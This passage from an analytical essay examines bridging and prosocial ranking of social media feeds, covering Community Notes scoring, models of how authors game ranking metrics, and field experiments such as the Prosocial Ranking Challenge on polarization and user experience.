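The problem would probably be worse in a feed. X decides on each note separately, so a note about a scam does not take the place of one about immigration. Posts in a feed compete for the same few places, and the post about a puppy would rank above the political ones. A ranker can limit this by comparing political posts only with each other. The ranker that used simulated Republicans and Democrats did something similar. It inserted posts where necessary so that at least 15% of each batch concerned political or social issues.

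Statements may also win wide approval by being vague. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested this on four datasets from Polis, an online consultation tool that groups participants by how they vote. It measured bridging as the lower of a statement's approval rates in two groups, and found no significant association between ambiguity and bridging in any dataset. This is encouraging, though people writing for a consultation have less to gain from a high score than people competing for an audience.

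The method can also work on a contentious subject. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) used the Community Notes equation to look for statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders might both support. It selected statements with a high intercept and a factor near zero, and others based on their lowest approval rate in any demographic group. Peacebuilders are unusually willing to look for common ground, so the exercise is weak evidence of how often such statements would turn up among the general public.

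### Which divide counts

The Community Notes model has one scale of viewpoints, and the pattern of ratings determines what it represents. To test whether one scale is enough, Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings, giving each rater and note a position on two scales. The scale with the larger divide matched left and right. They interpret the other as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine had the most extreme positions on it.

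A model with more factors can always fit old data better, so they also tested predictions of ratings not used to fit the model. On a later, smaller release of the data, one factor reduced the typical error from 0.377 to 0.309, a second reduced it to 0.290, and a third made almost no difference. They also estimated raters' positions without using any notes on COVID or Ukraine. The second factor still improved predictions of how those raters judged notes on both subjects, so it reflects something about the raters and not just the topic.

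A note might cite a public health agency that half of the left-wing raters and half of the right-wing raters trust. Those raters find the note helpful, and the others don't. On a left-right scale the line is flat at 0.5, so with the baseline of 0.3 from the earlier example, the intercept is 0.2. The one-sided library note had the same intercept, even though this note has brought together people who disagree about politics. The model represents it as a note that nobody feels strongly about.

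X rarely publishes notes that left and right rate alike but that divide raters by their trust in institutions. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused the least division on institutional trust, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding a second factor to the model would not change this by itself, because the intercepts of these notes are low with or without it. X would also have to decide whether to require agreement across both divides, which would be stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which would be looser.

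*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score statements in a consultation without choosing a single divide. To score one statement, the method takes each of the others in turn and splits the participants into those who approved it and those who did not. For example, a proposal for the library gets one score for how well it bridges supporters and opponents of a new car park, another for supporters and opponents of a tax rise, and so on. Its final score is the average. This should make it harder to overlook a divide, provided somebody has written a statement that exposes it.

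Prejudice that both sides share remains a problem whatever scale is chosen. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that some people on the left and right may dislike the same disadvantaged minority, and a post attacking that minority could then win approval from both sides. They suggest additional constraints on what a system should bridge. Somebody has to choose those constraints, and Ovadya would ask the people affected by ranking what it should reward, through a process he calls platform democracy.

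### Guarantees and publishing by precedent

Even when the opposed groups are fixed, it is hard to state exactly what a bridging score selects. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) write that methods like Community Notes have succeeded in practice but lack formal guarantees. Their own method offers guarantees to every subset of voters, not only to groups defined beforehand.

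Without these guarantees, an extra helpful rating can make a note fail. The unanimous note with twelve ratings just passes, with an intercept of 0.401. A thirteenth person then marks it helpful, but this rater is generous, with a baseline of 0.7, so the rating adds a residual of only 0.3. If nothing else in the model changes, the intercept drops to 0.396, the note fails, and X takes it down.

Reasonable formulas can also define even support differently. Blair and colleagues consider a statement that 60 out of 100 people approve, in a population with groups of 70 and 30. If the score is the lower of the two approval rates, it is highest when 60% of each group approves. Polis multiplies the rates, so its score is highest when 30 people from each group approve, which is 43% of the larger group and all of the smaller one. Blair and colleagues respond by stating the properties they want and proving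 which formulas have them. For example, they show that averaging over splits follows from three conditions: combining two sets of statements averages their scores in proportion to size, no voter counts more than another, and duplicating the whole electorate changes nothing.

Laprevotte proposes a rule for Community Notes itself that comes with guarantees. Language models now write notes alongside people, so he considers choosing which notes to publish the main bottleneck. His rule compares the ratings of a new note with the ratings of notes that X has already published. It keeps the Community Notes model's estimates of the raters but ignores its note intercepts and note factors.

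For each side of the viewpoint scale, the rule records four quantities: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number from raters far from the centre. Weights depend on how much a rating differs from the rater's usual generosity, up to a cap. The rule publishes a note if all of these conditions hold:

- The note's evidence is at least as strong on all eight quantities as that of five previously published notes.
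- No note that X rated unhelpful has evidence at least as strong as this note's on all eight.
- Total support reaches a minimum equivalent to about eight typical ratings.
- The note would still qualify after one more rating of maximum opposition from either side.

As long as the rater estimates and the list of precedents stay fixed, an extra supportive rating, such as the thirteenth rater's, can never disqualify a note. If the rule accepts one note, it also accepts any other note whose evidence is at least as strong on every quantity.

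Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. It would have published 105,019 of them, including about three-quarters of the 91,670 that X published. When both chose a note, the new rule was usually faster, by a median of 0.9 hours. To judge quality, he used ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. The share of helpful ratings was 85.8% for notes that only the rule chose, 86.5% for notes that only X chose, and 92.0% for notes that both chose.

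The added notes are therefore about as good as X's more marginal choices, at least in a replay of old data. About a third of those admitted early no longer qualified by the time X would have fixed their status, so X would need to keep checking them. Laprevotte also found that the rule makes coordinated promotion of notes easier but suppression harder.

The guarantees concern consistency with X's past decisions, so if X has been too lenient with some kind of misleading note, those notes become precedents too. The rule also takes its two sides from the existing one-factor model, so a note can meet all four conditions even if people who trust institutions and people who don't disagree about it.

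## The case that any rewarded score will be gamed

Sceptics expect text classifiers and agreement scores to fail in the same way once a feed rewards them. Every score leaves out part of its goal. Authors compete for a few places near the top of the feed, so they put their effort into whatever raises their score most easily. The first thing they drop is work on the part of the goal that the score leaves out. For example, a resident who spends an hour checking the library's accounts for a post gets no higher score from a civility classifier.

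Thomas and Uminsky think people will almost inevitably game a metric, particularly one with too much power. They cite the English health service, which set targets for emergency department waiting times in the 2000s. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, made patients wait in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Officially, hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were seen that quickly.

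Their example of automatic essay grading is closer to a text classifier. The software checks features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling, and it gave good marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. They also mention that output in Soviet factories clustered around the target. Similarly, if a ranker rejects posts with a frivolity score of 0.4 or higher, many posts will probably score just below that.

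Cases like these show how gaming works but not how common it is, since people write up the targets that went wrong. The hospital figures show that the official number overstated performance, but waiting times may still have improved somewhat.

### How large errors make a score useless or harmful

The results of El-Mhamdi and Hoang mentioned earlier show that very large errors can make a score useless or harmful even without gaming. Suppose a post's score is its merit, a number between 0 and 1, plus an error unrelated to merit, and the feed promotes posts that score above a threshold. A post with little merit needs a larger error to be promoted than a better post does. The score's usefulness then depends on how far promoted posts tend to overshoot the threshold.

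If errors in the score are normally distributed, very large errors are so rare that a poor post that passes the threshold usually does so by a small margin. Better posts pass by a slightly larger margin, so a higher score still indicates a little more merit. If the errors are exponentially distributed, the average margin is the same regardless of merit. Scores above the threshold then give no information about merit, and raising the threshold further neither helps nor hurts.

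If the errors follow a power law, posts that needed a larger error to reach the threshold overshoot it by more on average. For example, if the density of errors falls as *x* to the power −3.5, errors above *x* average 1.67*x*. With a threshold of 3, promoted posts with a merit of 0 then have an average score of 5, while those with a merit of 1 average 4.33, so a higher score among promoted posts is a sign of less merit.

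Even so, the damage is limited as long as the errors are unrelated to merit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that, in this case, raising the threshold first increases the average merit of the selected items, then lowers it back to the average for all items. At worst, the platform does as well as it would by picking items at random.

Selecting by score can do worse than selecting at random when bad items have larger errors. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give an example where low merit makes a large error more likely. As the threshold rises, the average merit of the selected items falls to the lowest possible value. They reserve the term "strong Goodhart" for this outcome, whereas the earlier paper used it for any negative correlation among the top items. In their example, merit fell faster when errors had a thinner tail, contrary to what the earlier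 results would suggest. A platform therefore needs to know which posts its classifier misjudges as well as how badly.

Feedback between recommendations and users' tastes can produce such errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose designers underestimate how strongly past recommendations shape a user's taste. They drew 100,000 settings for the recommender and compared the designers' measure of satisfaction with the true one. The two correlated strongly, at 0.8, but the setting that scored best on the designers' measure had a true value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting available. The simulation is a toy example and, as they acknowledge, not compelling evidence about real platforms.

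Gaming would also make the score's errors depend on merit if the authors with the least to offer gamed it the most. These results can't show whether those authors would, because they don't include anyone reacting to the score.

### Two producers competing for the top place

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, model producers who do react. There is one user and there are two producers, each with one item, and one item is worth more to the user than the other. The platform predicts several signals for each item. In the paper these are behaviours such as clicks and likes, but a prosocial score can take the same place in the equations:

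signal = value + bias + noise + effort

Bias covers the ways in which a signal departs from an item's value even when nobody games it, such as a user's readiness to click on things they don't value. Effort is whatever the producer adds by gaming. The item with the higher weighted total comes first. Each signal has three properties:

- Value-faithfulness (VF) is how much higher the signal is, on average, for the better item when nobody games it.
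- Noise is the variance of the error in predicting the signal, collected for all signals in a matrix Σ.
- Strategy-robustness (*A*) is how costly the signal is to game. An effort of *e* costs ½*Ae*², so doubling the effort quadruples the cost.

The top place is worth 1 to a producer, who subtracts the cost of any effort. In equilibrium, when neither producer can gain by changing effort alone, both choose

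e* = f(w·VF) A⁻¹ w

Here w·VF is the better item's average lead, and f is the density of the difference between the two items' noise, which is normal with mean zero and variance 2wᵀΣw. The value f(w·VF) is the rate at which an item's chance of coming first rises with its total, so it is large when the contest is close. Producers therefore put more effort into a signal the more weight it has and the easier it is to game.

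This example uses two posts about the library closure and two signals with invented values. The first signal is a civility score, with a value-faithfulness of 2 and a strategy-robustness of 1. The second is approval from both supporters and opponents of the closure, with a value-faithfulness of 1 and a strategy-robustness of 4. Each signal has a noise variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5.

1. The better post's average lead is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.
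2. The variance of the noise difference is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1.
3. The better post comes first when the noise doesn't overturn a lead of 1.5, which has a probability of 0.933.
4. The density of the noise difference at 1.5 is about 0.130.
5. Each author's effort is 0.130 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.065 on civility and 0.130 × 0.5 / 4 = 0.016 on approval.

Both posts' totals rise by about 0.04, so the lead is still 1.5. The better post therefore comes first with a probability of 0.933, the same as if neither author had gamed anything.

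This result counts against the sceptics. When one author's chance of winning rises, the other's falls by the same amount, so a slightly higher total is worth the same to both. Raising the total is also equally hard for both, so they make the same effort and the efforts cancel out. Each author loses about 0.0026 just keeping up with the other. Both authors' scores rise and their time is wasted, but readers see the same order.

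Milli and colleagues prove that the best weights for the user are proportional to value-faithfulness divided by noise variance, so strategy-robustness does not affect them. In the example, the best weight for the civility score is twice that for approval, even though civility is much easier to game.

| Weights (civility, approval) | Better post comes first | Effort on civility | Effort on approval | Cost to each author |
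|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.933 | 0.065 | 0.016 | 0.0026 |
| 0.67, 0.33 | 0.943 | 0.072 | 0.009 | 0.0028 |
| 0, 1 | 0.760 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.0060 |

The last row represents a platform that drops the civility score because authors can game it. Readers see the better post first much less often. The authors do worse too, because the two posts are now closer together and a little extra effort is more likely to change the winner.

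The published proof that there is only one equilibrium has a gap, since it checks the best-response condition only for the producer who is ahead. In this example, the calculation also holds for the producer who is behind. But if gaming were very easy and the noise small, the producer of the worse post might prefer to give up or to try much harder for the top place, and the two producers' efforts would no longer match.

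There is also no direct evidence that publishers' efforts cancel out on a real platform. Milli and colleagues tested their user-optimal weights on data from about 70 million links shared on Facebook. The top-ranked links included less misinformation and came from better-rated sites than those ranked highest under Facebook's own weights. But the test reordered old links, so their publishers could not respond to the new weights.

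### Unequal skill and changing quality

The efforts cancel only if both authors are equally good at gaming. Suppose the author of the worse post can game both signals at a tenth of the other's cost, perhaps because a campaign employs people to test wording. With the original weights, this author puts in ten times the rival's effort. The better post's lead shrinks from 1.5 to about 0.52, and its chance of ranking first falls from 0.933 to 0.70. If the better post's author has the same advantage instead, that chance rises to 0.96. Gaming therefore hurts readers when the authors who are better at it write the worse posts.

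It may well be common for the people who game a score to be the ones whose work is worse. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider this plausible for online sellers, since the less scrupulous ones may both buy fake reviews and cut corners on their products. People also differ in their costs of adapting to a rule and in how well they understand it, according to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of research on people who adapt to automated decisions. A resident who posts about the library once a year is at a disadvantage on both.

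Frankel and Kartik's model shows what unequal skill means for the weight on a score. A person's observed score is

x = η + mβγ

where η is the score they would have without gaming, β is the weight the decision-maker puts on the score, γ is the person's skill at gaming, and *m* is how easily anyone can manipulate it. If everyone has the same skill, all scores rise by the same amount and no information is lost. If skill varies, a higher weight mixes more of it into the score.

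In their numerical example, skill varies as much as the natural score does and is unrelated to it. A decision-maker who ignored gaming would set the weight β at 1, and the correlation between the observed and natural scores would fall from 1 to 0.71. One who kept re-estimating the weight from new data would settle at 0.68. The best weight, 0.59, is lower still because it discourages enough gaming to make the data more accurate. That weight is hard to maintain, because an analyst would find that 0.74 fitted the resulting data better and would have a respectable statistical argument for raising it. A feed that retrains and re-weights its civility score every month would drift toward a weight above the best one.

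Producers may also change the quality of their work, but the two-producer model rules this out by treating everything a producer does as gaming. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who choose how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Tricks also annoy users, who leave if a post has negative value to them.

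In a simple case of their model, a post is worth 1 + quality − tricks to the reader, and the ranker scores it as quality + tricks. A creator who adds 3 units of tricks must also add 2 units of quality, or the reader leaves. The ranker gives this post a 5, though it is worth 0 to the reader. Competition for rank has raised quality, but the reader would be better off if the platform picked posts at random. Creators would then have no reason to invest in quality or tricks, and the reader would get an effortless post worth 1.

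Immorlica and colleagues prove that making gaming more expensive can lower the average quality of what users consume. Creators still use tricks to compete, and they can't spend that money on quality.

They also looked for the predicted link between tricks and quality in survey data from 1,730 Twitter users. Tweets whose authors seemed angrier tended to have more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the feeds ranked by engagement. This is weak support, because the test treats anger as the trick and likes as the measure of quality. People who enjoy angry tweets would produce the same correlation even if the people writing those tweets had put no effort into quality.

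Creators in this model have to improve their posts to make up for the annoyance they cause readers, but gaming a civility score may not annoy readers. Few will leave because a post begins with "I respect everyone who sees this differently", so its author doesn't need to compensate with a better argument.

### When a reward brings real improvement

Proponents of prosocial scores can reply that effort to raise a score is not always gaming. A student who wants a better mark might study rather than cheat. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a reward can lead people to choose useful effort. In their example, a teacher sees only test and homework marks. Studying raises both, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers raises only the homework mark.

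The same reasoning applies to the two signals in the library example. Suppose an hour spent finding out what the other side objects to raises a post's civility score by 2 points and its approval by 2. An hour of rewording raises only civility, by 3 points, and an hour of arranging votes from friendly accounts raises only approval, also by 3. Each trick raises its own signal faster than honest work does. But raising both signals by 2 points takes 80 minutes with the tricks, 40 for each, and only an hour of honest work.

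Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition is that no mixture of other activities can match the desired one on every signal for less total effort. In this example, it comes down to

2/3 + 2/3 ≥ 1

When the condition holds, some set of weights makes honest work the author's best choice. If every hour is as productive as the last, civility can have any weight between one-third and two-thirds, with the rest on approval. With all the weight on civility, the author would only reword. If each trick instead raised its signal by 5 points an hour, an author could match an hour of honest work with 48 minutes of tricks (24 for each signal), and no set of weights would make honest work the best choice.

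They also prove that if any rule that rewards higher signals can bring about the desired effort, a weighted sum can too. This is convenient for platforms, whose rankers mostly use weighted sums already.

The theorem gives some support to Thomas and Uminsky's advice to use several metrics because it is harder to game them all at once. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring and quality of work. Thomas and Uminsky prefer not to combine the metrics into a single score, but a ranker has to put posts in some order, and Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a combined score can still reward the right effort.

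Adding metrics helps only if a trick that raises one doesn't also raise the others. The six bridging attributes in Jigsaw's formula are all scored from the same text, so an author could raise several of them by adding one sentence. Combining text scores with approval from opposed groups looks more promising.

Kleinberg and Raghavan consider one person at a time, without competitors. They assume that the evaluator knows how productive each activity is and that the person understands the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead studies people who may not fully understand the classifier or how their actions affect it, which is closer to the position of most people who post.

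Competition for attention can discourage honest work even when gaming is impossible. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, study a platform that gradually learns which creators are good. All effort in their model improves the content. Standard learning algorithms still drive effort toward zero, because they give each new post less and less influence on future recommendations. A creator who works hard today therefore gets only a tiny benefit later.

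Under their formula, this can be severe. Suppose costs rise with the square of effort, creators value a reward in the next round at 90% of one in this round, and the algorithm's learning rate is 1 divided by the square root of the number of rounds. If an effort of 1 costs as much as a recommendation is worth, effort cannot exceed about 0.09 after 10,000 rounds or 0.009 after a million.

Hu and colleagues propose that the platform stop recommending any creator whose quality falls below a threshold. With ten creators and the same costs, a well-chosen threshold keeps effort just under 0.3 in every round but the last. If the threshold is too high, creators would rather be dropped than do the work. With a hundred creators, the highest effort the rule can sustain falls below 0.1, because each creator's share of the recommendations is too small to justify more effort.

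Dropping authors for low quality requires the platform to observe quality directly. A feed that dropped authors for low civility scores would give them a strong reason to stay above the threshold, but they could do so by rewording their posts.

Hu and colleagues' advice that a platform respond quickly and firmly to what creators do also conflicts with Frankel and Kartik's advice to respond less than the data would justify. The advice differs because Hu and colleagues assume that effort always improves content, while Frankel and Kartik assume that it never does. A platform deciding how strongly to reward a prosocial score therefore needs to estimate how much effort honest work and gaming each take.

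That estimate is hard to get and may not stay accurate. Milli and colleagues think strategy-robustness is perhaps the hardest of their three properties to measure, because producers take time to adapt and they share their methods. They suggest asking producers what works. In the library example, honest work took less time than gaming both signals when rewording took 40 minutes. Once somebody circulates a template that cuts rewording to five minutes, gaming both signals takes 45 minutes, and no set of weights makes the hour of honest work worthwhile.

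## Whether higher scores bring better outcomes for users

Even if nobody games a prosocial score, ranking by it is pointless unless people are better off for seeing the posts it favours. The largest test of this is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a field experiment that Stray and colleagues ran during and after the 2024 American presidential election. It slightly reduced hostility between the parties, but people also reported slightly worse experiences on social media.

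### Five rankers and a control group

Participants installed a browser extension on a desktop computer. When they opened Facebook, Reddit or X, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which returned an altered feed. The control group's posts went through the same server and came back unchanged after the same half-second delay, so a slower feed can't explain any difference between the groups. The extension assigned each person at random to the control group or to one of five rankers:

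- *Uprank Bridging* sorted posts and comments by the plain average of Jigsaw's six bridging attributes.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used the second Jigsaw formula, which also subtracts points for toxicity and for divisive rhetoric.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of each feed, mostly with posts that GPT-4o had rated ideologically surprising, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
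- *Diverse Approval* replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to value.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 news outlets, up to 15% of what a user saw in a day.

The two Jigsaw rankers changed the order of posts enough to matter, moving a post by about 30% of the list's length on average, or 15 places in a list of 50.

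The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. The study ran from September 2024 to February 2025, with the Jigsaw rankers starting on 6 September and the others in October. The last survey took place in mid-January.

### The effect on polarization

The main outcome was affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. Participants rated each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and said how comfortable they were having friends in each party. The researchers combined the gaps in warmth and comfort into an index.

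Across the five rankers, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group. If the index is roughly normally distributed, the average person with an altered feed ended up less polarized than about 51% of the control group, compared with 50% if the rankers had no effect. On the 100-point scale, the gap between the parties fell by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40. The gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the long run, so Stray and colleagues conclude that the rankers reversed two and a half years of growth. The fall in the index is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the 1.5-degree fall is significant only at the 10% level.

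The table gives the effects of each ranker. An asterisk marks those significant at 5%.

| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
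| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |

*Uprank Bridging* is the purest test of a prosocial score, because it only moved high-scoring posts up. Its estimated effect is −0.015, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to +0.02. That range includes both no effect and an effect as large as the best ranker's. The Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility*, an entry in a library of design ideas for online platforms, describes the evidence for this approach as "a single null result" and suggests that platforms may need to demote hostile posts as well as promote civil ones.

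The results weakly suggest that higher scores bring better outcomes for users. Subtracting points for toxicity and divisive rhetoric changed the effect on polarization from −0.015 to −0.042, but Stray and colleagues could not distinguish the two rankers statistically. *Add News* did as well as the better Jigsaw formula without scoring the tone of any post. A platform that wanted less polarization could therefore have selected some reliable newspapers instead of scoring posts for constructiveness.

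The polarization index is also a proxy. Treated participants felt slightly warmer toward the other party (by 0.025 standard deviations) and slightly cooler toward their own (by 0.028). Neither change is statistically significant on its own, but if the estimates are right, about half of the improvement came from people liking their own party less. Someone whose rating of their own party fell from 80 to 75 and whose rating of the other party fell from 40 to 38 would count as less polarized, despite liking both parties less.

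### Time on the platforms

The paper's title claims less polarization "without sacrificing engagement", but the evidence on engagement is less clear than the polarization result. Stray and colleagues report that, across all five rankers, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These figures are within 0.001 minutes of the separate results for the two Jigsaw rankers combined. A simple average over all five rankers would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X.

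The statistical model probably explains the match. It compares each person with others who enrolled on the same date and were on the same day of treatment on the same calendar day. The control group's days of treatment were counted from early September, when the Jigsaw rankers began, so most users of the three rankers that began in October had nobody to be compared with. The polarization estimate, which comes from a simpler model without this problem, is very close to the average of the five separate effects.

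*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the team's preregistered plan, defined the main measure of time as the total across Facebook, Reddit and X. That total fell by 0.19 minutes a day from an average of about 8.5, a change that was not significant at the 5% level. One of the five rankers, *Diverse Approval*, significantly reduced the total, by 0.30 minutes a day, and cut time on X by about a sixth. The other four all raised time on X. The team doesn't know why X differed from Facebook and Reddit.

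The title therefore describes four of the rankers accurately but the fifth poorly. Two of the altered feeds significantly increased the time people spent on X, which is evidence, at least for that platform, against the assumption that a company's own ranking already gets as much of people's time as any ranking could.

### Worse experiences and outcomes that did not move

An index of user experience fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Participants answered four questions about each platform, asking whether in the past two weeks they had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of the fall.

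*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's summary for general readers, offers two explanations: the team did little user testing of the rankers, and news about the other party may be depressing. The index can also fall when users are better informed. Someone who sees more accurate reporting about a war will truthfully answer that they saw something bad for the world, which counts as a worse experience. A platform that optimized the index could therefore raise it by hiding news about the war.

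Well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence and beliefs about the other party's support for violence did not change significantly. General trust in people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

Some of these null results concern the outcomes the rankers were designed to improve. *Add News* was meant to increase knowledge of the news, but its estimated effect on that knowledge was slightly negative. *Challenging Stereotypes* was meant to correct exaggerated beliefs about the other side, but its users' estimates of the other party's support for violence rose by 0.072 standard deviations, an effect significant only at the 10% level. GPT-4o may have been right that the posts challenged stereotypes, but that evidently did not guarantee that readers would drop those stereotypes.

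An average effect of zero can also hide opposite effects in different groups. The altered feeds lowered Republicans' scores on the news quiz by 0.147 standard deviations, significant at the 1% level, while Democrats' scores rose slightly. This is one of two dozen subgroup comparisons, so the result may be due to chance, but a platform would want to check it before changing everyone's feed.

### How firm the result is

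The team registered ten primary outcomes, so at least one is fairly likely to look significant by chance. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, an early plan, committed the team to correcting for this, but the published significance levels are uncorrected. The simplest correction would divide the 5% threshold by ten, to 0.005. The fall in user experience would still be significant, but the fall in polarization, with a p-value of about 0.02, would not.

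This correction is probably too strict here. Four of the five rankers aimed to reduce polarization, so it was not picked from ten outcomes after the fact. All five estimates also point in the same direction. But the experiment's evidence for worse experiences is at least as strong as its evidence for lower polarization.

Many people also dropped out. Of the 16,823 who filled in the first survey, 3,739 (22%) filled in the last, whereas the registered plan allowed for retention of up to 80%. Dropout was about equal in the treated and control groups, so it probably did not create the effect. But it made every estimate less precise, and people who keep a researcher's extension for months may differ from everyone else.

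Among participants who had not used X in the two weeks before treatment, the polarization effect was only −0.015 and not significant. When the analysis also included people who used X for up to five minutes a week, the effect was again −0.027. The smaller effect among non-users is therefore more likely to be noise than a sign that the rankers worked only on X.

Prosocial Ranking Challenge argues that even a small effect matters if a platform can apply it to everyone and sustain it. Brief interventions such as conversations and quizzes reduce the gap by 5.4 degrees on average, but their effect wears off. The team also thinks its experiment understates what a platform could do, because it could not change feeds on people's phones. Participants' exposure was indeed low, since about half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of about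 8.5 minutes.

### Classifiers that measured something else

A score can go wrong before anyone has a reason to game it, as happened with some of the team's classifiers. The nuance classifier tracked comment length, which the researchers blame on poor training data. They dropped it, along with the classifiers that flagged constructive posts, such as the one for profanity. They also dropped the classifier for severe toxicity because its scores were nearly identical to those for ordinary toxicity, and keeping both would have counted the same quality twice.

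The description of a ranker can also name a quality that the ranker does not score. The main text of the paper still describes the better Jigsaw ranker as promoting posts that "contained nuance", although neither Jigsaw ranker used the nuance score.

In a lecture in April 2026, Ceren Budak, one of Stray's colleagues on the project, spoke about how difficult it is to construct outcomes and about the project's reliance on toxicity scores. The registered plan included the average toxicity of the posts that participants saw and wrote. If the published evidence had consisted of those numbers, *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* would have had an unfair advantage, because a ranker that demotes toxic posts will almost automatically lower the toxicity of a feed. The surveys are a better test because they don't use a classifier to score the answers.

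### Removing hostile posts from X

An earlier experiment focused on hostile posts. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. The experiment lasted ten days, with the first three as a baseline.

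A language model scored political posts on the eight anti-democratic attitudes that Jia and colleagues had turned into prompts. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about 11% of an average participant's feed. One group's feeds ranked these posts much lower, which cut exposure by 91% compared with its control group. Another group's feeds included extra hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%.

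People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did. Both results are barely statistically significant. The confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. Chance is a less likely explanation for either result because two separate experiments found opposite effects.

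The effect does not seem proportional to the change in exposure. The first group saw an average of 85 fewer hostile posts a day and the second saw only 11 more, yet feelings changed by about the same amount. This may be noise, since the intervals are wide. The added posts may also have had an unusually strong effect, because the researchers chose ones that agreed with the reader's politics. Either way, a platform can't assume that harm will fall in proportion to a hostility score.

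Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw fewer hostile posts on X reported feeling less angry and less sad when asked within the feed, but the difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. They found no significant change in time spent on X or in likes, reposts and replies.

The 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found is a change in warmth toward the other party only, while Stray and colleagues' 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap in warmth between the two parties, which also shrinks when people cool toward their own. Stray and colleagues see the two results as an early sign of replication, but their experiment, which was larger and longer, found no significant effect on warmth toward the other party alone.

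Together, the two experiments modestly support demoting hostility. The evidence for promoting constructive posts is weaker, because only one field experiment tested that by itself, and it showed no clear effect.

### What a diversity score counts

Diversity of exposure has a longer research history than civility, and its scores are simpler to compute. One common measure is source entropy. Nikolov, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Online Social Bubbles*, used it to compare the websites people reached from social media with those they reached from search engines:

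H = −Σ pₛ log₂ pₛ

Here pₛ is the share of posts (or clicks) from source *s*. With a base-2 logarithm, H is in bits. If all ten posts in a feed come from one outlet, H is 0. If eight come from one outlet and the other two come from two different outlets, H is 0.92. If ten outlets supply one post each, every share is 0.1 and H is log₂ 10, or 3.32, the maximum for ten posts.

The measure is based on the intuition that reading ten pages from ten sites is more diverse than reading ten pages from one. Nikolov and colleagues say they ignore ideological slant to avoid subjective judgements. Ten outlets with the same slant therefore also score 3.32.

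One remedy is to count viewpoints instead of outlets. *Does Offline Political Segregation Affect the Filter Bubble?* (2014) computes entropy over political stances and divides it by its maximum, which gives a number between 0 and 1. A simpler measure is the share of cross-cutting posts, which are those from the side the reader disagrees with. The table applies all three measures to a resident who opposes the library's closure and sees ten posts about it.

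| Ten posts in the feed | Source entropy (bits) | Stance entropy (0 to 1) | Cross-cutting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten outlets, all against closure | 3.32 | 0 | 0% |
| One newspaper, five articles on each side | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Ten outlets, five careful arguments on each side | 3.32 | 1 | 50% |
| Ten outlets, five insults from each side | 3.32 | 1 | 50% |

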